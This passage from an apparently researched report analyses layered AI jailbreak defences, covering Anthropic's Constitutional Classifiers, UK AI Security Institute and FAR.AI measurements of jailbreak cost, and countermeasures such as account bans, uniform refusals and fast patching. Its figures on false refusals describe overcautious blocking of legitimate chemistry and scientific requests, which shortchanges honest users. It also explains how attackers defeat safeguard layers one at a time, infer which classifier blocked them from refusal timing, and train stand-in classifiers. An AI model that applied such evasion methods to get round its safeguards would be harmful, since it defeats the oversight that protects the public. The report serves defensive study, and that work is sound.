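Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, because both test sets consist of requests that resemble forbidden ones. But a limit on refusals set using ordinary requests doesn't protect people who ask unusual ones. The researchers had set the middle activation classifier's threshold to block 1 percent of a collection of general instructions, and at that threshold it blocked 26 percent of the counterpart requests. Llama 2 couldn't be used to test whether layers interact, because it refused half of the counterpart requests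 with no layers and all of them behind the full stack.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the burden its classifiers impose and how well they withstand attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The name comes from a constitution, a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. A language model used the list to write harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them.

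One classifier checks the input and the other checks the output, and either can block on its own. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

An output classifier that works this way can't remove what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts through the system and found that in 117 cases, just over 1 percent, the user would have seen harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer.

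The researchers had people attack one system and measured the everyday drawbacks of another. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, told them how it was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

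None of the participants' 113 reports showed all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no participant got more than six answers, even across several reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error kept sending text after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bug bounty on the first-generation system had produced one universal jailbreak.

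The second system used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It required 23.7 percent more computation. Automated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused almost half of all traffic, so its results are little evidence of how well the system with the low refusal rate would resist human attackers.

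Sharma and colleagues used a shared budget to choose thresholds for the second system. They tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within fixed limits on false refusals. They also found that training on examples from the list of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent. A classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without refusing more honest users.

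Some users face far more false refusals than the average of 0.38 points indicates. On 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written for experts, false refusals reached 26 percent, compared with 1.5 percent on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small classifiers aren't accurate enough on advanced chemistry.

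Nearly all of the added computation came from the input classifier. In a sample of real traffic, the average request, including any earlier conversation and documents, was 19,323 tokens long, while the average answer was 607. Reducing the computation needed to screen the whole conversation would therefore save much more than doing the same for answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the prototype's layers by replaying a random tenth of the attackers' requests against partial stacks:

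| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier cut the rate by a factor of seven, and the output classifier cut what remained by a factor of four. These reductions don't show that the layers compound against an adaptive attacker, because the attackers had written their requests for the full stack, often changing the question so much that even an unprotected model rarely gave a harmful answer. An attacker facing only the input classifier would have written different requests. The table also leaves out how many false refusals each classifier added, so it can't show whether a single stricter classifier would have done as well without causing more false refusals than the two together.

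### The 2026 successor

An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful in the context of the question. The first-generation output classifier checked only the answer, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange as the answer is generated. They then built two versions that use escalation to reduce compute.

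The table compares the paper's own implementation of the first generation with the three newer systems. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | How it decides | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | Veto by either classifier | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
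| Exchange classifier | One classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | Escalation from a small classifier to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version | Escalation from an activation classifier, then a combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A single classifier that checked the whole exchange was apparently harder to beat than two that each checked half of it. Attackers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per query against the single classifier when both systems' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single classifier used a larger model to read answers than the two-classifier system did, which is also why it cost 50 percent more.

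The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final version were no better than the two-stage version, attackers would find at most one serious jailbreak in that many queries about half the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. If nothing had improved, a gap that large in favor of the newer systems would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the forbidden questions partway through.

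Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They took 30 hours to find the one serious jailbreak, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. By the same standard, attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the first generation, taking an average of 27 hours for each, and one against the exchange classifier, taking 100 hours. Participants in the bounty program found none against the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

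### Where the savings and the extra protection came from

The two-stage version cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from replacing the exchange classifier with one built from a newer model, which cut the cost threefold. The other factor of about 1.8 came from the two-stage design and other engineering improvements. The small first classifier accounted for 77 percent of the remaining cost because it examined all traffic and passed only about 10 percent to the second stage.

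In the final version, an activation classifier takes over this screening. It needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open model from Google, for which an activation classifier would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Anthropic estimates that the whole system costs roughly 1 percent as much to run as Claude Opus 4.

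The activation classifier sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × activation classifier's score + 0.45 × larger classifier's score.

The system refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges it escalates. If the activation classifier could refuse exchanges on its own at the same threshold, the system would refuse at least 5.5 percent of traffic.

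To test whether the two kinds of classifier complement each other, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers whose work was not used in training. They set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, so no combination could look better by refusing more. The activation classifier did almost as well as the larger separate classifier. Combining these two worked substantially better than using either alone, while combining the larger separate classifier with a smaller one brought only a modest gain. The larger separate classifier's scores also correlated more closely with the smaller one's than with the activation classifier's.

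This is good evidence for pairing layers that work differently, because the comparison holds the false-refusal rate fixed. But the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the combinations' results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. The attacks were also a fixed collection, so the result doesn't show how much harder an adaptive attacker would have to work.

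The activation classifier worked better when it read every layer of the guarded model's network than when it read only some. Averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training also helped, because otherwise one misleading word could make a harmless answer look dangerous. The researchers also trained it to focus on the passages that looked most harmful, so that it wouldn't learn to flag harmless openings that came before harmful text. Leaving out either training change let more attacks through.

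Honest users gained less from the final version than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system, using the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first generation refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also refused more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage version. On its own, the activation classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers may again be refused more often than the average rate suggests.

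Escalation also gives an attacker two ways past the classifiers. The attacker can keep the activation classifier's score low enough that the exchange never reaches the larger classifier, or let the exchange escalate but keep the combined score below the blocking threshold. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final answer. The activation classifiers in the seven-layer study stopped almost nothing that an adaptive attacker produced on Vicuna, but each read only one layer of a small model's network. Cunningham and colleagues don't report which way their one successful attacker used.

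## What it costs to break deployed systems, and what AI attackers change

Anthropic organized the tests of its Constitutional Classifiers itself, but two outside organizations have measured the effort needed to break systems from several companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counts the hours its experts need. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the cost in dollars.

### Hours of expert work

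Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and try to get answers that a company's policies forbid. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

The institute compared the effort needed to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes, because a usable weakness was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far more time than its experts did.

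The UK government presented this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. But the institute doesn't name the two models or say that one company made both, so some of the gap may be a difference between companies. The first attack, unlike the second, also relied on somebody else's discovery. A developer can increase the attack time from minutes to hours by closing one well-known hole, without adding a layer.

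Progress has also been uneven. The institute often found systems much easier to break on subjects other than biology, partly because companies build some monitoring layers for a single kind of harm. Basic, widely available attacks broke some recent systems. More capable models weren't clearly harder to break. In a public contest to attack AI agents, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies attributes robustness to investment in safeguards, not to the model's intelligence.

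In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including agentic tasks that took several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier model took seven hours to jailbreak, but that test concerned biology, which companies defend more heavily, so the two times don't show that progress has stalled.

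OpenAI strengthened its layered safeguards for GPT-5.6, which it launched in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers and reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent. Forkast reports that these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed exploits for them.

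The testers had extensive grey-box access to GPT-5.6, meaning information about the system that an ordinary user wouldn't have. If that included feedback from each layer, they could work on the layers one at a time. The hours they spent are therefore a better guide to how long a well-informed attacker would need than to how long an outsider would.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by randomly combining techniques from a widely accessible set, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand from the same set. No attack changed in response to the model it faced.

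The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain. Attacks that passed were tested on 24 new requests from the same domain, and those that worked on half of these were tested on the full set of 72. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests, or 75 percent.

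| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

An attack appears in the table if it was universal in at least one domain, and it counts once even if it was universal in several. The first two dollar figures are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced.

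The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal, a test of 1,000 would still include none about 5 percent of the time. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into dollars, so the figure depends on the size of their test and can't be used to tell which of the two stronger models is harder to break. It also applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing attacks from the same kit.

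An expert who adapts may spend much less. FAR.AI's attacks also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the institute's experts had needed only six hours to break its cyber safeguards. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labor. The two teams may have faced different versions of the safeguards, since OpenAI updated them after the institute's test. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, too, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while the institute found several. Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public tracker in December 2026, also found that newer models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

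The dollar figures for Grok and Gemini also depend on what the researchers count. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the average price of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, adjusting for near-duplicate jailbreaks. By that method, a cyber jailbreak on Grok costs $206, which is more than a jailbreak for chemical weapons, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats costs.

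The cost also depends on the attacker's procedure. In the second estimate, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones. An attacker who fully tested every candidate would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. On Gemini, a cyber jailbreak would cost about $6,200 instead of $581. The models stayed in the same order at every setting the researchers tried, so the figures are good evidence of how the models rank. But Timm and colleagues say the figures aren't absolute prices for an attacker without FAR.AI's tools.

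A test without attacks would have hidden most of this gap. When the researchers made each of 360 harmful requests plainly, ten times per model, Claude complied with none of them, Grok complied with 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini complied with one each, which made those two look equally safe.

### What the rankings reveal about layers

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on defense in depth. That is plausible, but the leaderboard doesn't test it, because the four systems differ in their models, training, filters and developer effort, and the researchers attacked each system only as a whole. The institute's 40-fold difference has the same limitation, because the institute credits safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks without saying how much each contributed.

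The closest thing to evidence about a single layer is how often a system blocked requests before the model began to answer. Timm and colleagues measured this on plain requests, with no attack. The table shows those rates beside their estimates of the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain.

| Domain | Gemini: blocked before answering | Gemini: cost | Grok: blocked before answering | Grok: cost |
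|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosive | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

A filter seems to explain Gemini's column. Google's system blocked nearly every biology request before the model wrote anything, and random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain. In the other domains, the system blocked almost nothing, and a jailbreak cost a few hundred dollars.

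The other systems fit this pattern less well. Grok's system blocked 39 percent of chemical requests, yet it was cheapest to break in that domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only about 1 percent of chemical requests at this stage, but attackers found no jailbreak, so refusal training or later checks must have protected it. Google may also have trained Gemini to refuse more firmly in biology, in which case the filter explains only part of Gemini's resistance there.

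The biology results are less certain than the other results suggest, because the automated graders missed a third of the real successes in a sample of biology answers that people had also judged. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. Attacks can still pass the threshold, as the tester's ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 show, but where the results list zero jailbreaks, the graders may have missed some that worked.

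Outsiders can rarely run the same search with and without one layer, because they can't switch off a company's safeguards. Some testers get partial access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model without its API-level safeguards, which OpenAI runs around it. Without them, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as how different mutations might affect a virus's pandemic potential. The outer layers therefore had something left to stop, but this doesn't show how much they add to an attacker's costs.

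OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 stack "more than the sum of its parts." If that means the layers compound, the company could support the claim with this kind of comparison.

### The value of a jailbroken answer

Automated search has got past the classifiers on deployed commercial models with access only to the systems' replies. The UK AI Security Institute found that the answers universal jailbreaks produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

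The second finding matters because an attacker who beat every layer could still fail if the jailbreak lowered the quality of the model's answers. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and the attacker can't check them. If the model gets each answer right 95 percent of the time, all ten are right about 60 percent of the time. If the jailbreak reduced that accuracy to 80 percent, all ten would be right only about 11 percent of the time.

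Part of the case for layering is that an input disguised well enough to pass every layer may yield a poorer answer. If the answers stay nearly as good, the developer loses that extra protection, and the attacker pays little beyond the cost of finding the jailbreak.

### When tries become a hundred times cheaper

AI has already made some skilled attack work very cheap. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute tested the model without the cyber guardrails on its public version, and the target was a computer network, so the result doesn't measure any AI safeguard. But it suggests what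 someone with an unguarded model might pay for days of expert-level searching.

The earlier attacker, who beat three layers one at a time in 3,000 tries, would spend $3,000 at a dollar a try. If AI cuts the price of a try to one cent, the same search costs $30. To bring the cost back to $3,000, the developer has to make the attack take 300,000 tries.

If costs multiply, the developer can do this by adding one layer that admits one try in 100, because that layer multiplies the number of tries by 100. If costs add, the new layer has to require the missing 297,000 tries by itself. A layer that admits one try in 100 would add only 100 tries, which would cost one dollar in total.

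Between these cases, the answer depends on *r*, the chance that a beaten layer stays beaten. Each of the three existing layers lets through one try in 1,000. The last column shows how strict a fourth layer must be to restore the original cost of an attack.

| *r* | Tries needed with three layers | Share of tries the fourth layer may admit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 297,000 |
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 1 in about 87,000 |
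| 0.1 | 111,000 | 1 in about 11,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10 million | 1 in about 1,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1 billion | 1 in about 99 |

Even if the attacker loses a solution half the time, the developer needs a new layer about 87 times as strict as any of the old ones. The new layer must be stricter still as tries get cheaper. If tries became another 100 times cheaper and the costs of breaking each layer added together, the fifth layer would have to admit no more than one try in 29.7 million. A layer that strict would probably also refuse many honest users.

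AI may also reduce the number of attacks needed by choosing them better. In FAR.AI's results for Gemini, random search produced one universal jailbreak for every 56 attacks, while the experienced tester produced one for about every two. On Grok, random search succeeded in one attack in 16 and the tester in about three in four. An AI that matched the tester's judgment would need 26 times fewer attacks on Gemini than random search. If each attack also became 100 times cheaper, the search would cost 2,600 times less. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither method found any universal jailbreaks, so the tester's judgment brought no measurable gain.

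That judgment mostly helped attacks on systems that were already weak. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a correlation of 0.93. An AI attacker with similar skills might therefore widen the gap between weak and strong systems before it threatened the strong ones.

On a deployed system, part of the price of each attempt is the provider's charge for the query, which a more capable attacker can't lower. In the example, by contrast, AI can reduce the whole price.

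### Reusing one jailbreak

An attacker pays to find a universal jailbreak once and can then reuse it. At FAR.AI's average of $278 for Gemini, using one jailbreak for 100 harmful requests brings the search cost to $2.78 per request. If 100 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, each pays $142. Sharing it among 100 people cancels a hundredfold rise in the search cost, even if the developer achieved that rise with layers that multiply the cost.

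This saving shrinks if the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks. If an attacker needs help for 60 days and each jailbreak is fixed after ten days, the attacker needs six jailbreaks, which would cost $85,200 at $14,200 each. If the developer never notices the first one, the attacker pays only $14,200. Sharing a jailbreak widely lowers the price for each user but also makes the developer more likely to find it.

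Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers who discover one have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A jailbreak may therefore keep working for much longer than it would take to fix. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't patch the copies people already have. Users of these models can also switch off separate classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training.

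### Moving to the weakest provider

An attacker can also choose whichever model is cheapest to break among those that can give the answer, which cost $58 on FAR.AI's July averages. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each made their stacks ten times harder to break, an attacker willing to use Grok would still have paid $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the whole field's security depends greatly on its weakest frontier model.

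Biology was an exception, because random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. An attacker relying on random search would therefore have gained nothing by switching models. Stronger layers protect the public more in a domain where every provider of a capable model has them.

The differences between providers persisted in newer models, at least on a related test. Gray Swan measured prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed the planted instructions 2.3 percent of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model can resist planted instructions and still help a user who asks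 for something harmful, so Google's low rate doesn't mean it has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker who switches to a system with weaker safeguards is at a disadvantage if that system is also less capable. The institute cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay access to their newest dangerous abilities, giving governments and companies time to prepare. This delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. There is no delay if one of the leading models is easy to break.

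### Defenders can search too

Developers can run the same automated searches as attackers, but they also have full access to every layer, can see which one stopped each attempt, and can retrain the system on whatever gets through. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about 80 years. OpenAI said it would continue the search after launch, and that it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, fixes them and tests again.

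OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it repeatedly attack models that defend themselves. GPT-Red finds new strategies as it trains and is currently strongest at prompt injection.

In a simple model, cheaper search could favor the defender. Suppose a stack has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and the first successful search costs $1,000. If the developer finds and repairs 99 of them, an attacker has to search 100 times as long to find the last one. Each repair makes the next jailbreak harder to find, so removing 99 costs the developer about $419,000. If AI makes search 100 times cheaper for both sides, the developer can do the same work for about $4,190, and the attacker has to spend $1,000 to find the last jailbreak, the same amount the first one cost before AI.

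The developer in this example has several advantages that a real one may lack. The number of jailbreaks is fixed, repairs cost nothing and never fail, and no repair opens a new hole. In practice, there may be far more jailbreaks to find. FAR.AI's kit alone allows more than 100 million combinations, although many are minor variations. An attacker can also wait for better AI and use it on a system that the developer tested with weaker tools, which gives the developer a good reason to keep searching for jailbreaks after launch.

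Defenders may also benefit from models that reason step by step before answering. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring that reasoning because it can reveal harmful intent even when the final answer disguises it. Users don't receive the raw reasoning, so the model doesn't have to follow their instructions about how the reasoning is written. Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI and a co-author of the leaderboard, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI for mass harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* partly attributes his change of view to the rise of reasoning models.

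GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available evidence of what a large defensive search achieves. It withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet the institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch. One would expect both results if OpenAI had removed most of the easily found jailbreaks and left some of the harder ones. But OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5, had the same pair of results, so these results don't show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance came from the 700,000 hours of search.

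## Measures that raise the cost of every attempt

When a developer finds and repairs jailbreaks, an attacker needs more tries to find the next one. The developer can also make each try more expensive. An attacker's total cost is roughly

total cost = tries × (cost per try + chance of detection × cost of losing the account).

Suppose an attempt costs one cent in computing, the provider detects one attempt in 100 and closes the account behind it, and a replacement account costs $50. Each attempt then costs an average of $0.01 + 0.01 × $50 = $0.51, which is 51 times the cost without detection. These values are illustrative, but they show that a small risk of losing an account can cost an attacker far more than the computing.

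Another classifier may raise the cost of an attack much less than the risk of losing accounts does. An attacker who can beat three layers one at a time needs 3,000 tries, which cost $30 at one cent each. A fourth classifier of the same strength adds 1,000 tries and raises the cost to $40. The risk of losing accounts raises it from $30 to $1,530. The developer would have to add 150 classifiers to get the same increase.

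An attacker who finds a way past a classifier can reuse it, but risks losing the account on every try. That risk therefore multiplies the cost of the whole search, even when the costs of getting past each layer only add up. Cheaper computing doesn't remove the risk. If AI cut the price of a try from one cent to a hundredth of a cent, the cost of a try with detection would fall only from 51 cents to 50.01 cents.

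The risk of a ban adds little to the cost of a try if either the chance of detection or the cost of a replacement account is low. If a replacement account costs ten cents, a 1 percent chance of detection adds only a tenth of a cent per try. The formula also assumes that every try is equally likely to be detected and that the attacker can continue from a new account. An attacker may be able to word requests so that monitoring misses them, but would learn little about how to do so from a ban that arrives days later, after hundreds of tries.

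### Hiding which layer acted

Some measures increase the number of attempts an attacker needs rather than the effort or money each one takes. If every refusal looks the same and takes the same time, the attacker can't tell from a refusal which safeguard blocked the attempt, and so can't work out how to beat the safeguards one at a time.

McKenzie and colleagues found that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs over successive requests. They recommend having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier blocked the request, and running each request through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that the speed of a refusal doesn't reveal that the input classifier was responsible. They didn't run their attack on a pipeline with these changes, so it is unknown how much the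 changes would help.

Equal timing takes extra computation, because the system has to process requests it has already decided to refuse. It also conflicts with escalation, where only suspicious exchanges go to a slower check, because the delay can reveal that the first check flagged the exchange. To hide that, the developer must slow down every answer or run the slower check on everything.

An output classifier that stops an answer partway is even harder to disguise, because the user can see that the model had begun to answer. The developer could hold back each answer until the classifier had read all of it, but honest users would then wait longer for every reply and find it harder to learn why the system had refused them.

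### Private classifiers and random choice

Hiding feedback does little to stop an attacker who can practice on a good copy of the classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues consider this kind of attack harder to prevent. They advise developers not to release their classifiers, or closely related ones, as open models or public moderation services. They also suggest training classifiers on private data or building them from a base model that only the company has.

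A private classifier is meant to make inputs that beat the copy fail on the real system. There is some evidence that this works, since none of the 50 inputs that Leong tried on an unrelated classifier got past it. But two companies that train classifiers separately may still leave some of the same gaps, because both classifiers have to recognize real harms in ordinary language. A secret key doesn't have this weakness because it is a random number, so knowing how the cipher works doesn't help anyone guess it. An attacker can also train a stand-in for a classifier, and McKenzie and colleagues note that another research team did this.

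Keeping a classifier private also makes outside testing harder. A developer who shares the classifier with independent testers gives them the access that makes an attack easier, and has to trust them to keep it secure.

A developer could also keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each request. Suppose there are five, and an attacker has found an input that beats only one of them. The input gets through one time in five, so the attacker needs five tries on average. That costs five cents without detection and $2.55 with it. Random choice therefore adds little if the attacker can try again.

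Choosing the classifier at random helps more while the attacker is still searching for wording that works. A failed attempt may mean that the new wording was worse or that a different classifier read it, so the attacker has to repeat attempts to find out which. The developer could also assign each account one classifier permanently. Repeating a request from the same account would then be useless, and the attacker would need five accounts on average, which would cost $250 at the earlier price.

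Running all five classifiers on every request would force the attacker to get past all of them, but it would take five times the computation and wrongly refuse more requests. Choosing one at random means running only one classifier per request. This helps only if the classifiers have different weaknesses, because an input that can get past all five will get through whichever one the system picks. Neither Alotaibi and Ahmed nor McKenzie and colleagues tested random choice, so the case for it here is based on arithmetic.

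### Detecting the search and closing accounts

An automated search may send thousands of similar requests, most of which fail. Account monitoring can detect this pattern across requests even if the other layers miss it.

For their staged attack, McKenzie and colleagues ran 51,200 rounds of search on their own pipeline, judging possible attacks on 16 harmful requests in each round. The same search on a commercial service would have required at least 51,200 × 16 = 819,200 requests. These would cost $8,192 at one cent each, or about $418,000 and 8,192 accounts with the illustrative risk of detection included.

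Spreading requests over many accounts saves the attacker money only if it lowers the chance of detection. If the provider always catches an account on its hundredth try, the attacker has to buy an account for every 100 tries, which costs the same as a 1 percent risk of being caught on each try. To detect attackers who spread their requests, the provider has to connect accounts that belong together, for example by payment details or similar requests.

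Identity checks raise the cost of replacing a banned account. An attacker who needs only an email address to open an account can replace a banned one in a few minutes, but if the provider verifies a person or company first, the attacker has to find another identity to use. Some attackers will also fear prosecution, which may deter them more than any loss of money. The added cost still depends on the price of a replacement, and a stolen account may be cheap even if its owner went through a thorough check.

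Many people reach a model through another company's product, so the model's developer may see one business account where there are thousands of users. If a customer attacks the bakery's assistant, the developer can't close that customer's account and would have to cut off the bakery. The bakery is better placed to act. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that monitoring end users may also be relevant to companies that build on a developer's model. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

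Mistaken bans are worse for honest users than mistaken refusals. If monitoring wrongly closes one account for every 100,000 harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 such requests a year has about a 1 percent chance each year of losing the account. A developer can reduce this harm by having a person review each account before closing it, but the delay gives attackers more tries. Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. An attacker banned by one company can also switch to another.

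### Fast patching

A patch can force the attacker to search for a new jailbreak. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed help for 60 days had to find six jailbreaks because the developer fixed each one after ten days. The patches multiply the cost by six only if every search starts from nothing. If a small change to the old jailbreak often gets past the patch, each new search might cost a tenth as much as the first. The six jailbreaks would then cost 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as much as one.

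A developer gains more by repairing the weakness behind a jailbreak than by blocking the reported version. Some weaknesses take much longer to repair than others. A draft severity scale from Anthropic allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model and is unlikely to be fixed soon.

Patching also depends on learning about jailbreaks early. Anthropic runs a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement that lets signatories share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing could help one company fix a weakness before attackers who found it elsewhere try it on that company's systems.

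A repair can also break something that used to work. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends automatically running a standard series of attacks after every model update or prompt change. This can catch old weaknesses that return, but the list of attacks is fixed, so like any test that doesn't adapt, it can miss attacks that aren't on the list.

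### Restricting who gets the dangerous functions

Some requests are harmless or dangerous depending on who makes them. A security professional testing a client's network may use the same methods as a criminal breaking into one. Anthropic classifies penetration testing and the development of exploits (working attacks on software flaws) as high-risk dual use. It writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier can't reliably determine this from the request, because an attacker can claim to be anyone.

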